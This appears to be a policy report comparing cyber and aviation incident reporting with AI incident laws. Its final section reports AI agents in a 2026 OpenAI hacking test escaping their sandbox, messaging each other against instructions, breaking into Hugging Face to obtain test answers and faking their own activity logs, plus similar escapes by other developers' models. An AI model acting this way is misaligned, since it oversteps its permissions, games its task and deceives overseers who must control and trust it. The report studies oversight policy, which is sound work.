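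The TSA could move so quickly because Congress had already given it the power to issue emergency security directives without the usual public consultation. The companies' complaints show what can go wrong when an agency skips consultation, but they were mainly about the technical instructions in the second directive. The TSA kept the duty to report incidents and only extended the deadline.

### The 2022 reporting law

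Pipelines are only a small part of one sector, and Congress wanted reports from all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. It was already alarmed by an attack in 2020, when Russian spies hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds and used it to break into at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The government found out because FireEye, a security firm that was itself a victim, discovered the intrusion and chose to make it public. Supporters of voluntary sharing can fairly call this a success, but nothing required FireEye to come forward, and no other victim had raised the alarm even though the spies had been inside some networks for months.

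In March 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes the law as replacing a voluntary system with a mandatory one. Under the law, a company must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. It must also send updates when it learns something important.

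CIRCIA requires a report only when an incident does real damage. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists the main tests: a substantial loss of data or of access to systems, a serious effect on safety, a major disruption of operations, or a significant break-in through another company such as a supplier. If a firewall stops a hacker from entering a power company's control room, the company doesn't have to report the attempt. CIRCIA therefore leaves near-misses to voluntary sharing, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends for AI.

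CISA can respond in stages if it believes that a company has failed to report:

1. It asks the company for the information.
2. If it has no adequate answer after 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena, a legal order to provide the information.
3. If the company ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the case to the Attorney General, who can sue.
4. A court can then punish continued refusal as contempt.

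These powers are weaker than they look. CIRCIA sets no fine for missing the deadline, so a company that fails to report can usually avoid punishment by answering CISA's first request, though lying in a report is a crime. In the first section's formula, F is close to zero for a company that complies when asked. CISA also has to suspect an incident before it can ask about it, the same circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe for AI models used only inside a company.

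CIRCIA relies more on rewarding companies that report on time. Public-records laws don't apply to the reports, plaintiffs can't use them as evidence in court, and a regulator can't punish a company solely because of what its report contains. Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, a company that hands over information only after a subpoena loses these protections. This design is sensible because companies benefit from reporting early and CISA doesn't have to catch every company that fails to report.

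None of this is in force yet, more than four years after Congress passed the law, because CISA first had to write a detailed rule. It published a draft in April 2024, then missed both the legal deadline for the final version and its own target of September 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October and that it was still under review in mid-November. In late November the government still hadn't published the rule, and National Law Review expected it to take effect in early 2027. The law has already taken more than twice as long as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, although people often criticise voluntary arrangements for being slow to produce anything.

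### Objections to required reports

Companies complain most about having to report the same attack several times. A bank hit by ransomware may have to tell its federal regulator within 36 hours, CISA within 72 hours and its investors within four business days. It may also have to notify states whose residents' data leaked. In 2023, a Department of Homeland Security council counted 45 federal reporting requirements already in force, administered by 22 agencies.

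Under CIRCIA, a company that has sent a similar report to another federal agency needn't send one to CISA if that agency and CISA have agreed to share reports. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements. But if the banking regulators don't sign an agreement with CISA, a bank still has to write two reports.

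Cost is a weaker objection. CISA estimated in 2024 that its draft rule would cover about 316,000 organisations and cost them $1.4 billion over 11 years, or about $400 a year each. It expected about 210,000 reports over that period, fewer than one per organisation. Industry groups consider such estimates too low, and the average doesn't reflect the difficulty of writing a report during an attack, when a company's security staff are busiest. Even so, a serious ransomware attack can cost a company millions of dollars, so a report that helps another company avoid one would save enough to cover the cost of many reports.

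Some critics expect CISA to receive more low-value reports than it can handle. Cautious lawyers will usually advise companies to report anything that might count as substantial, and CISA's sharing programme has already shown that millions of indicators can be of little use to people who can't sort them. To make reports easier to compare, CISA introduced a voluntary form on 9 November 2026 that asks companies to describe what the attackers did in a standard vocabulary, so that analysts can spot when the same group has attacked organisations in different sectors and states.

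Forms won't help much without people to read the reports, though. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Daniel says CISA has sent fewer alerts over the past year and attributes the drop to lower staffing and funding. If CISA can't turn reports into warnings, companies will do the work of reporting and get little back.

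The most troubling objection is that hackers may steal the reports. In January 2024, hackers broke into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments, along with personal details of people the plants had submitted for terrorist-watchlist checks. They got in through a remote-access product made by Ivanti, four days after CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in it.

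CISA had encrypted the data and found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it still warned the plants that someone might have had access to their information. Federal law had required high-risk plants to submit that information. The law behind the programme had expired in July 2023, so for six months CISA had been holding sensitive files for a programme it no longer had the authority to run.

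The breach shows that each added detail makes a collection of security information more attractive to steal. It doesn't show that governments should never collect such information, because companies get hacked too and CISA can't warn anyone about an attack it hasn't heard of. A report on a ransomware attack can be useful without a full map of the company's network, and an agency can delete old reports it no longer needs. Chemical plants had to describe their weaknesses in advance, whereas CIRCIA reports mainly cover attacks that have already happened, and by then companies have often fixed the weakness the attacker used.

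### A protection that keeps expiring

CIRCIA won't replace the 2015 Sharing Act. The Congressional Research Service points out that shared indicators can help prevent an attack, while incident reports describe attacks that have already happened. The government needs both kinds of information, but it has nearly lost the 2015 act several times.

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It lapsed again for a few days until President Donald Trump signed another extension on 3 February, which ran to the end of September. This extension was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to the lawyers' briefing *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). It therefore covered companies that had kept sharing during the gaps,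 though they couldn't have known at the time that it would. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that Congress extended the Act again in September, to 11 December 2026.

Almost everyone involved wants a longer renewal. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support one only if it comes with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He is angry about CISA's past efforts to influence what platforms let people post about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the Act with CISA, the agency that shares its initials.

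The lapses offer a rough test of how much the legal protection matters. The Congressional Research Service warned that without it, the exchange of information between companies might collapse. Daniel told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change", though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This is one person's impression, and the lapses were short enough for companies to expect the protection to return. But it seems plausible that established relationships can survive a lapse, while a company still deciding whether to join has good reason to wait.

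A long renewal of the Act is closer than it has been for some time. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill containing a provision, Section 1706, that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that 35 business associations urged Congress on 1 November to keep the provision. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that on 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took the first procedural step towards a large package that would fund the government and might also include the defence bill. Senators were still negotiating the text eight days before the Act was next due to expire.

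### What carries over to AI

CISA has already tried to apply the partnership model to AI. In January 2025 it published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. About 150 specialists from agencies and companies contributed, and CISA tested the ideas in two simulated attacks. The playbook, which is entirely voluntary, has checklists of details to share, such as which AI system an attack affected and how the attacker got in, and explains how CISA will handle the information it receives.

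The playbook has two weaknesses. It relies on the 2015 Sharing Act to protect companies that share information, so it is weaker whenever the Act lapses. It also depends on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's main partnership with technology companies. The Record reported that in 2024 an advisory committee demanded changes to that partnership after participants complained of mismanagement and slow responses to their tips. Companies have little reason to keep sending warnings if they hear nothing back.

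AI isn't one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, though there are proposals to designate it as one. This would probably change less than supporters hope. Information technology is already a sector, and the largest developers are too big for the small-business exemption, so CIRCIA will probably cover them anyway. A designation would give AI companies a lead agency in the government and perhaps their own sharing centre, but it wouldn't by itself require anyone to report a dangerous capability. The new sector's boundary would also be awkward to draw, since hospitals, banks and power companies all use AI.

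Neither cybersecurity law was designed for that kind of information. The table applies the laws' definitions, as of late 2026, to five things an AI developer might learn. Lawyers could dispute some of the answers, and the final CIRCIA rule could change the last column.

| What the developer learns | Does the 2015 Sharing Act protect sharing it? | Would CIRCIA require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers have stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Yes, for details of the attack | Probably |
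| Users have found a jailbreak | Arguably, as a way past a security control | Probably not |
| Its own AI agent has broken into another company | Yes, for the method of attack | Probably not from the developer, though perhaps from the other company |
| A test shows that a model could help to make a biological weapon | No | No |
| Its training data includes unlicensed books | No | No |

Daniel believes that the Act's definitions already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would like Congress to add others, such as one for distillation attacks. This would help companies share information about attacks on them, but it wouldn't cover the information in the last two rows of the table, including the biological weapons test results that a government would most want to see.

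A company that reports a cyberattack is usually its victim, whereas a developer that reports a dangerous model is reporting a problem with its own product. Colonial could blame a criminal gang, and going to the FBI helped it recover more than $2 million of the ransom. A developer can't expect much sympathy, and the government will most likely ask it to delay a release or spend more on safeguards. A hacked company may have to admit to failures of its own, though, as Colonial did when it disclosed careless security around an old account. Even so, few of the hundreds of thousands of potential victims volunteered for CISA's programme, and AI developers, which have more to lose by speaking, will probably volunteer even less about their own failures.

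Trade secrets are also a much smaller problem in cybersecurity. A bank loses no advantage over its rivals by revealing the address of a hacker's server. A useful report on an AI model may have to explain how the developer trained it or why a safeguard failed, which can be valuable to a competitor. The legal tools from cybersecurity could still work for AI, since both laws let a company give the government confidential information without losing its trade secret protection. But the information would be much more valuable, so the chemical-security breach would be a stronger argument against sending it to an agency with poor security.

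It's also harder to say when the reporting period for AI should start. A company can count 72 hours from the arrival of a ransom note, but evidence that a model is dangerous may build up over weeks of tests, with researchers disagreeing about what the results mean. A law for AI could use the date of a particular test result instead, though the developer would then have some control over the date because it decides when to run the test.

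Reports would be easier to manage in AI. CIRCIA covers about 316,000 organisations, but only a small number of companies train frontier models, so an agency could read every report and telephone its author. Duplicates and low-value reports would be much less of a burden. But CISA's method of protecting sources wouldn't work as well. Removing a bank's name hides it among hundreds of others, but if a warning describes a new training method that only six companies could have tried, the other five may guess where it came from.

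## Aviation: required accident reports and protected voluntary reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud when its crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance. They descended to 1,800 feet too early in the approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the details to other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

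The United States has a voluntary reporting system for aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It receives about 10,000 reports a month, many from people describing their own mistakes, whereas CISA's programme for sharing information about cyber threats has had trouble attracting contributors.

### How the voluntary system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. It soon brought in NASA, which can't fine an airline or suspend a pilot's licence, to run the programme, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA still helps to pay for the system and provides the legal protection.

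Anyone may send a report. Of the 8,846 that arrived in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418 and flight attendants 1,302. Most of the rest came from air traffic controllers, mechanics, dispatchers and the military. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. They may telephone the reporter to ask for details.
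2. If the report describes a hazard, they can alert an organisation with the power to fix it, without identifying the reporter.
3. NASA returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name, as proof of filing. It deletes its own record of the name.
4. Selected reports go into a public database with all identifying details removed, and NASA destroys the originals.

The strip is valuable because a pilot who broke a rule can use it to avoid a penalty. The FAA may still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

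- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have noticed it.

Reports about accidents and crimes also lose their confidentiality. NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

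Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, gives a typical example of a voluntary report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to "remain clear" of restricted airspace, so Accascina thought he had permission to enter and flew through a corner of it. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on another day. He reported it because NASA would protect his identity and the FAA would not punish an honest mistake.

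Some hazards are easy to fix once someone reports them. In 2023, a report led the FAA to discover that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for a holding pattern (the loop that aircraft fly while they wait) near Chicago. The FAA arranged to correct the charts. At Los Angeles airport, pilots could mistake a closed area of pavement for part of the taxiway. The airport replied that its markings met the required standard, so a mandatory system that looked only for broken rules would have missed this hazard. The airport still agreed to enlarge and move the painted "X".

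ASRS has collected more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. As critics of near-miss reporting fear, the system receives many minor reports, but aviation pays experts to sort through them. However, the system's then director told InvestigateWest, a news organisation, some years ago that only about 20% of reports received full processing and that funding had been flat since 1997.

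It is also hard to prove how many lives the system has saved because, as NASA acknowledges, nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen. The corrected charts are good evidence that the reports are useful. The number of reports doesn't measure how safe flying is, since it also depends on how willing people are to write them.

### Accidents that operators must report

Airlines and other aircraft operators can't choose whether to report a crash. Under Part 830 of the federal transport regulations, they must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates accidents. An accident means that someone died or suffered a serious injury, or that the aircraft suffered substantial damage. Operators must also report certain serious incidents, even if everyone is safe. These include:

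- a fire or a collision in flight;
- a failure of the flight controls;
- a crew member becoming too ill to work;
- an airliner landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway;
- a conflict on a runway that forces a crew to act immediately to avoid a collision.

The last two can be near-misses, so aviation requires reports of the most alarming near-misses and leaves the rest to ASRS. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international rules also require countries to investigate near-misses, under the principle that investigations shouldn't assign blame.

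The two channels can cover the same event. If an airline pilot lands on a taxiway by mistake, the airline must notify the NTSB, and the pilot can still report to NASA and seek protection from a penalty. If the landing badly damages the aircraft, it counts as an accident and the protection no longer applies.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines reporting in nine US industries: aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It uses seven dimensions to describe a reporting system, and the table applies them to the two aviation channels.

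| Dimension | Voluntary reports | Required reports |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning, though the FAA may punish violations separately |
| Who reports, and to whom | Individuals, to NASA | Aircraft operators, to the NTSB |
| Type of incident | Safety | Mainly safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazards and near-misses | Accidents and listed serious incidents |
| Enforcement | None | Legal duty |
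| Anonymity | Confidential, then NASA removes the name | The operator is known |
| What happens afterwards | Alerts, public database, newsletter | Investigation, public findings, recommendations |

### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems are meant both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because the two goals require opposite designs. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while agencies without enforcement powers can more easily win the trust that voluntary reporting needs. A regulator may also prefer not to hear about failures that make it look bad.

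Mandatory reporting usually applies to serious harm, and it works badly when the threshold is vague. American carmakers once had to give regulators documents about safety defects, but the requirements were unclear. Some manufacturers denied that their cars had defects, and one later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. Precise rules can also fail if they leave a gap. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

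Near-misses matter because they are so much more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. A system restricted to serious harm would have collected very little of this evidence. Yet most official definitions of an AI incident, including those of the OECD and the EU AI Act, depend on harm that has already happened, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out. (US federal guidance of October 2026 does define a "control near-miss", Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes.)

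### Would pilots' reporting work for AI companies?

Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard of voluntary reporting but doubt it would transfer easily to AI. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but employees can use it only if their company joins, and just 23 of about 800 companies had done so by 2022. Some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Pilots don't need their airline's permission to report to NASA, which is probably a large part of why ASRS succeeded.

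An AI version of NASA's reporting system that relied on companies would have a worse version of the railways' problem, because a handful of frontier developers would be reporting on themselves while competing fiercely with one another. NASA receives reports from thousands of individual pilots, and readers can learn little about an airline from any single report.

Governments could instead invite reports from the developers' employees, who number in the thousands. An engineer who saw an agent escape its test environment could tell a neutral agency without waiting for the company's lawyers to approve the report. This seems the more promising way to copy ASRS, but while pilots mainly fear the FAA, the engineer would need protection from being fired or sued by the company for revealing its secrets. Unions help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, and AI companies have almost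 no unions.

The FAA can also offer pilots something valuable, a promise not to suspend their licences. It may well learn of a violation even if the pilot doesn't report it, because controllers watch aircraft on radar. Justin Philip Flores, a reader of the CircleID article, pointed out that an AI oversight body has no equivalent of radar. In the first section's formula, p and F are both higher for a pilot who stays silent than for most AI developers. A developer that expects neither discovery nor a penalty gains little from a promise of leniency.

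Two plans would have a neutral recipient for AI reports. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, a House bill of June 2026, would have NIST run a programme for voluntary reports of AI flaws. Most importantly, NIST doesn't regulate AI developers, just as NASA doesn't regulate airlines. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has published a proposal for an exchange called SAFE, in which organisations would share findings about AI incidents. Governments could join only as observers, with no control over it. Accascina objects that this leaves out a public body like NASA, and argues that individual reports should stay confidential while the lessons become public. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* adds that SAFE offers participants no legal safe harbour.

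### The case for a safe harbour

A good incident report records what a company's engineers knew and when. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want this information. If reports aren't protected, a company's lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible. Wei and Heim warn that companies may even keep fewer records to avoid creating evidence, in which case they learn less from their failures. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports.

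*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving companies that disclose near-misses liability protection or good-faith credit with regulators. One objection is that a reckless developer could avoid the consequences of its recklessness by disclosing it. Flores thinks lawmakers would struggle to win support for such an offer after the AI containment failures of summer 2026.

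Much of this objection doesn't apply to aviation's rules because their protection is so narrow. They cover honest mistakes that are reported promptly and exclude accidents, so they take nothing away from people harmed in a crash. An AI safe harbour could similarly cover near-misses and keep the report itself out of court, while letting victims of any harm sue using logs, emails and testimony.

Two of the conditions would be hard to adapt to AI, though. It's usually clear whether a pilot meant to enter restricted airspace, but people will disagree about whether an escape was inadvertent if the developer ran the test knowing that its safeguards were weak. The five-year condition suits a pilot who rarely breaks a rule, but a company running millions of agents could lose its protection after one violation and then have no reason to report the next incident. Lawmakers could apply the condition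 separately to each type of failure, so that a developer lost protection only for repeating a mistake it had promised to fix.

### Who would investigate?

The NTSB establishes what happened in a disaster, so ASRS doesn't have to. The NTSB has no regulatory power, invites the companies involved to contribute their expertise, and publishes its findings. The law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. AI has no established equivalent of the NTSB. Developers largely investigate their own incidents, which critics consider a conflict of interest, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

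GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara of the AI policy institute GovAI, recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. It would also:

- require developers to report near-misses;
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- make it easier to trace an action to a particular AI agent;
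- specify what data developers must preserve;
- try out safe harbours for early, candid reports;
- make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first of these conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's advice. As a compromise modeled on aviation, a law could list a few near-misses that developers must report, such as an agent getting out of its test environment without harming anyone, and leave lesser warnings to a protected voluntary system. A short, specific list wouldn't overload the agency with trivial reports.

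On 18 November 2026 Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in the House. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the causes of major cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. The board couldn't regulate companies or enforce rules, and its reviews wouldn't assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. ExecutiveGov reports that a majority of the board's members would have to approve each investigation and that the board would publish its criteria for choosing cases.

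These limits would make companies more willing to cooperate, as they do with the NTSB. Placing the board inside CISA is riskier. The NTSB began as part of the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in the 1970s so that it could criticise other agencies freely. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, dismissed the members of its Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

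A bill that Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced in September is closer to the NTSB model. It would create an independent five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board could subpoena evidence, would have to publish its findings, and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near-misses. But both bills focus on cyber incidents. If a test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, neither board would have an obvious reason to investigate.

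## The Hugging Face breach and the state incident-reporting laws

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack and accessed some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face had stopped the attack and informed law enforcement, but it didn't know whose AI model was behind it.

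Five days later, OpenAI said that the attacker was its own software. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, guessed that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test, and broke in to get them, although nobody had told them to attack another company.

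California already had a law that required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. State officials decided that this wasn't one.

### Warning signs since May

OpenAI gave a much fuller account on 26 August. Most of the attack came from a research model that the company never planned to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the trouble had started two months earlier:

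- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent left a message for other agents, although OpenAI meant them to work separately.
- **26 May:** An agent got onto the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed activity of this kind in late May.
- **26 June:** Agents gained administrator access to a software service inside OpenAI.
- **4–5 July:** The agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI's security team opened an investigation, closed some of the holes and let testing resume.
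- **8 July:** Agents got back onto the internet and started exchanging messages again.
- **10–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **19–20 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its agents to the breach.

The people leading the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

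METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, published an independent report on the same day. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the report says that about 1,200 agents found the message board, 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs. But OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded to what it knew. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, said this left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

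### Other escapes that summer

OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in the same week that it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. On 20 July it said it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 28 July it added that its models had got into four accounts on other online services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests.

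Shortly after the first disclosures, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta and several other developers had reported nothing similar, though this didn't mean that nothing had happened. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anthropic had disclosed four by 9 September, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Also in September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies.

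Outsiders found some of the incidents first. Hugging Face caught the intruder in its own systems. British government testers reported an incident involving an Anthropic model, separate from the four that Anthropic disclosed. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI hadn't made public.

Four of the largest developers admitted to such incidents within about two months, after years in which hardly anyone had. Perhaps they searched their old logs after hearing about the Hugging Face breach. Admitting to an escape is also less embarrassing when a rival has already done so, which fits the worry Kolt and colleagues describe about being the only company to report.

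### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but only California's law was in force in July 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. Illinois's takes effect the same day, though many of its duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

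The laws share most of their definitions, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the California statute. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A model can qualify even if its developer never releases it, so being internal didn't exempt OpenAI's research model from the law.

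All three laws define a critical safety incident as any one of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

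A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

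These thresholds are very high. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a developer's best model, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under the first category unless someone got hurt as a result.

The laws differ more in their procedures. The table draws on the California text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

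| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
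| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| First yearly report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours and let the developer report to any suitable authority, such as the police.

An ordinary report doesn't have to contain much. State agencies must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A hypothetical statement for the Hugging Face breach is, "Models in an internal test left their test environment and entered another company's systems." A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

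Only large developers must submit the summaries of risk from internal use, which are confidential. Under these laws, the summaries are the states' only regular source of information about models the public can't see. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish risk assessments of internal models, but lawmakers removed this requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York may share the summaries with other government bodies. The California and Illinois laws expressly allow such sharing only for incident reports and reports from employees, so a worrying summary sent to either state might never reach a federal agency that could act on it.

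Incident reports are also exempt from public-records laws. Agencies must keep trade secrets out of their yearly public accounts of incidents, which also leave out names. A developer therefore can't plausibly say that reporting an incident to California would make its trade secrets public.

### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

The breach killed or injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each of that category's conditions and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

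The law requires deception, and an agent can get past a control without deceiving anyone. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve their task. The case for deception became considerably stronger in August, when METR and Redwood reported that the agents had faked activity logs. A lawyer could still argue about whether the agents did this to mislead OpenAI, and whether software can intend to mislead anyone.

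People also disagree about whether the breach happened "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, didn't intend it to provoke an attack on a real company.

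Arnold and Llerena have the better reading, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and the test was of hacking, not deception. KQED describes an experiment that fits the exclusion much better. In April, an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, escaped from a closed system and sent a message because a researcher had asked it to. Some of the conduct of OpenAI's agents also took place outside an evaluation, since they began exchanging forbidden messages during training in May, before the test that led to the breach.

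Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The breach did little financial damage, and reading another company's files is far removed from killing 50 people. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do if something went wrong, and not every improvement can be reportable.

But there is a good argument that the incident did demonstrate increased risk. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that models were reaching a level of capability that could allow "real loss of control". Those statements would make it awkward for the company to argue otherwise in court.

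A developer has to report an incident only when all of the conditions are met, so it may not have to report even if each condition is arguable. Suppose a company's lawyers estimate a 70% chance that a court would find deception, a 70% chance that the test exclusion doesn't apply, and a 40% chance of increased risk. If these are independent, the chance that the incident is reportable is about 20% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4). These figures are invented, but a cautious lawyer could easily reach a similar result and advise the company that it needn't report.

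The law also puts the steps in the wrong order, as Arnold and Llerena point out. Officials usually need a detailed account of an incident to judge whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but under the fourth category, the developer does not have to provide one until it has answered those questions itself.

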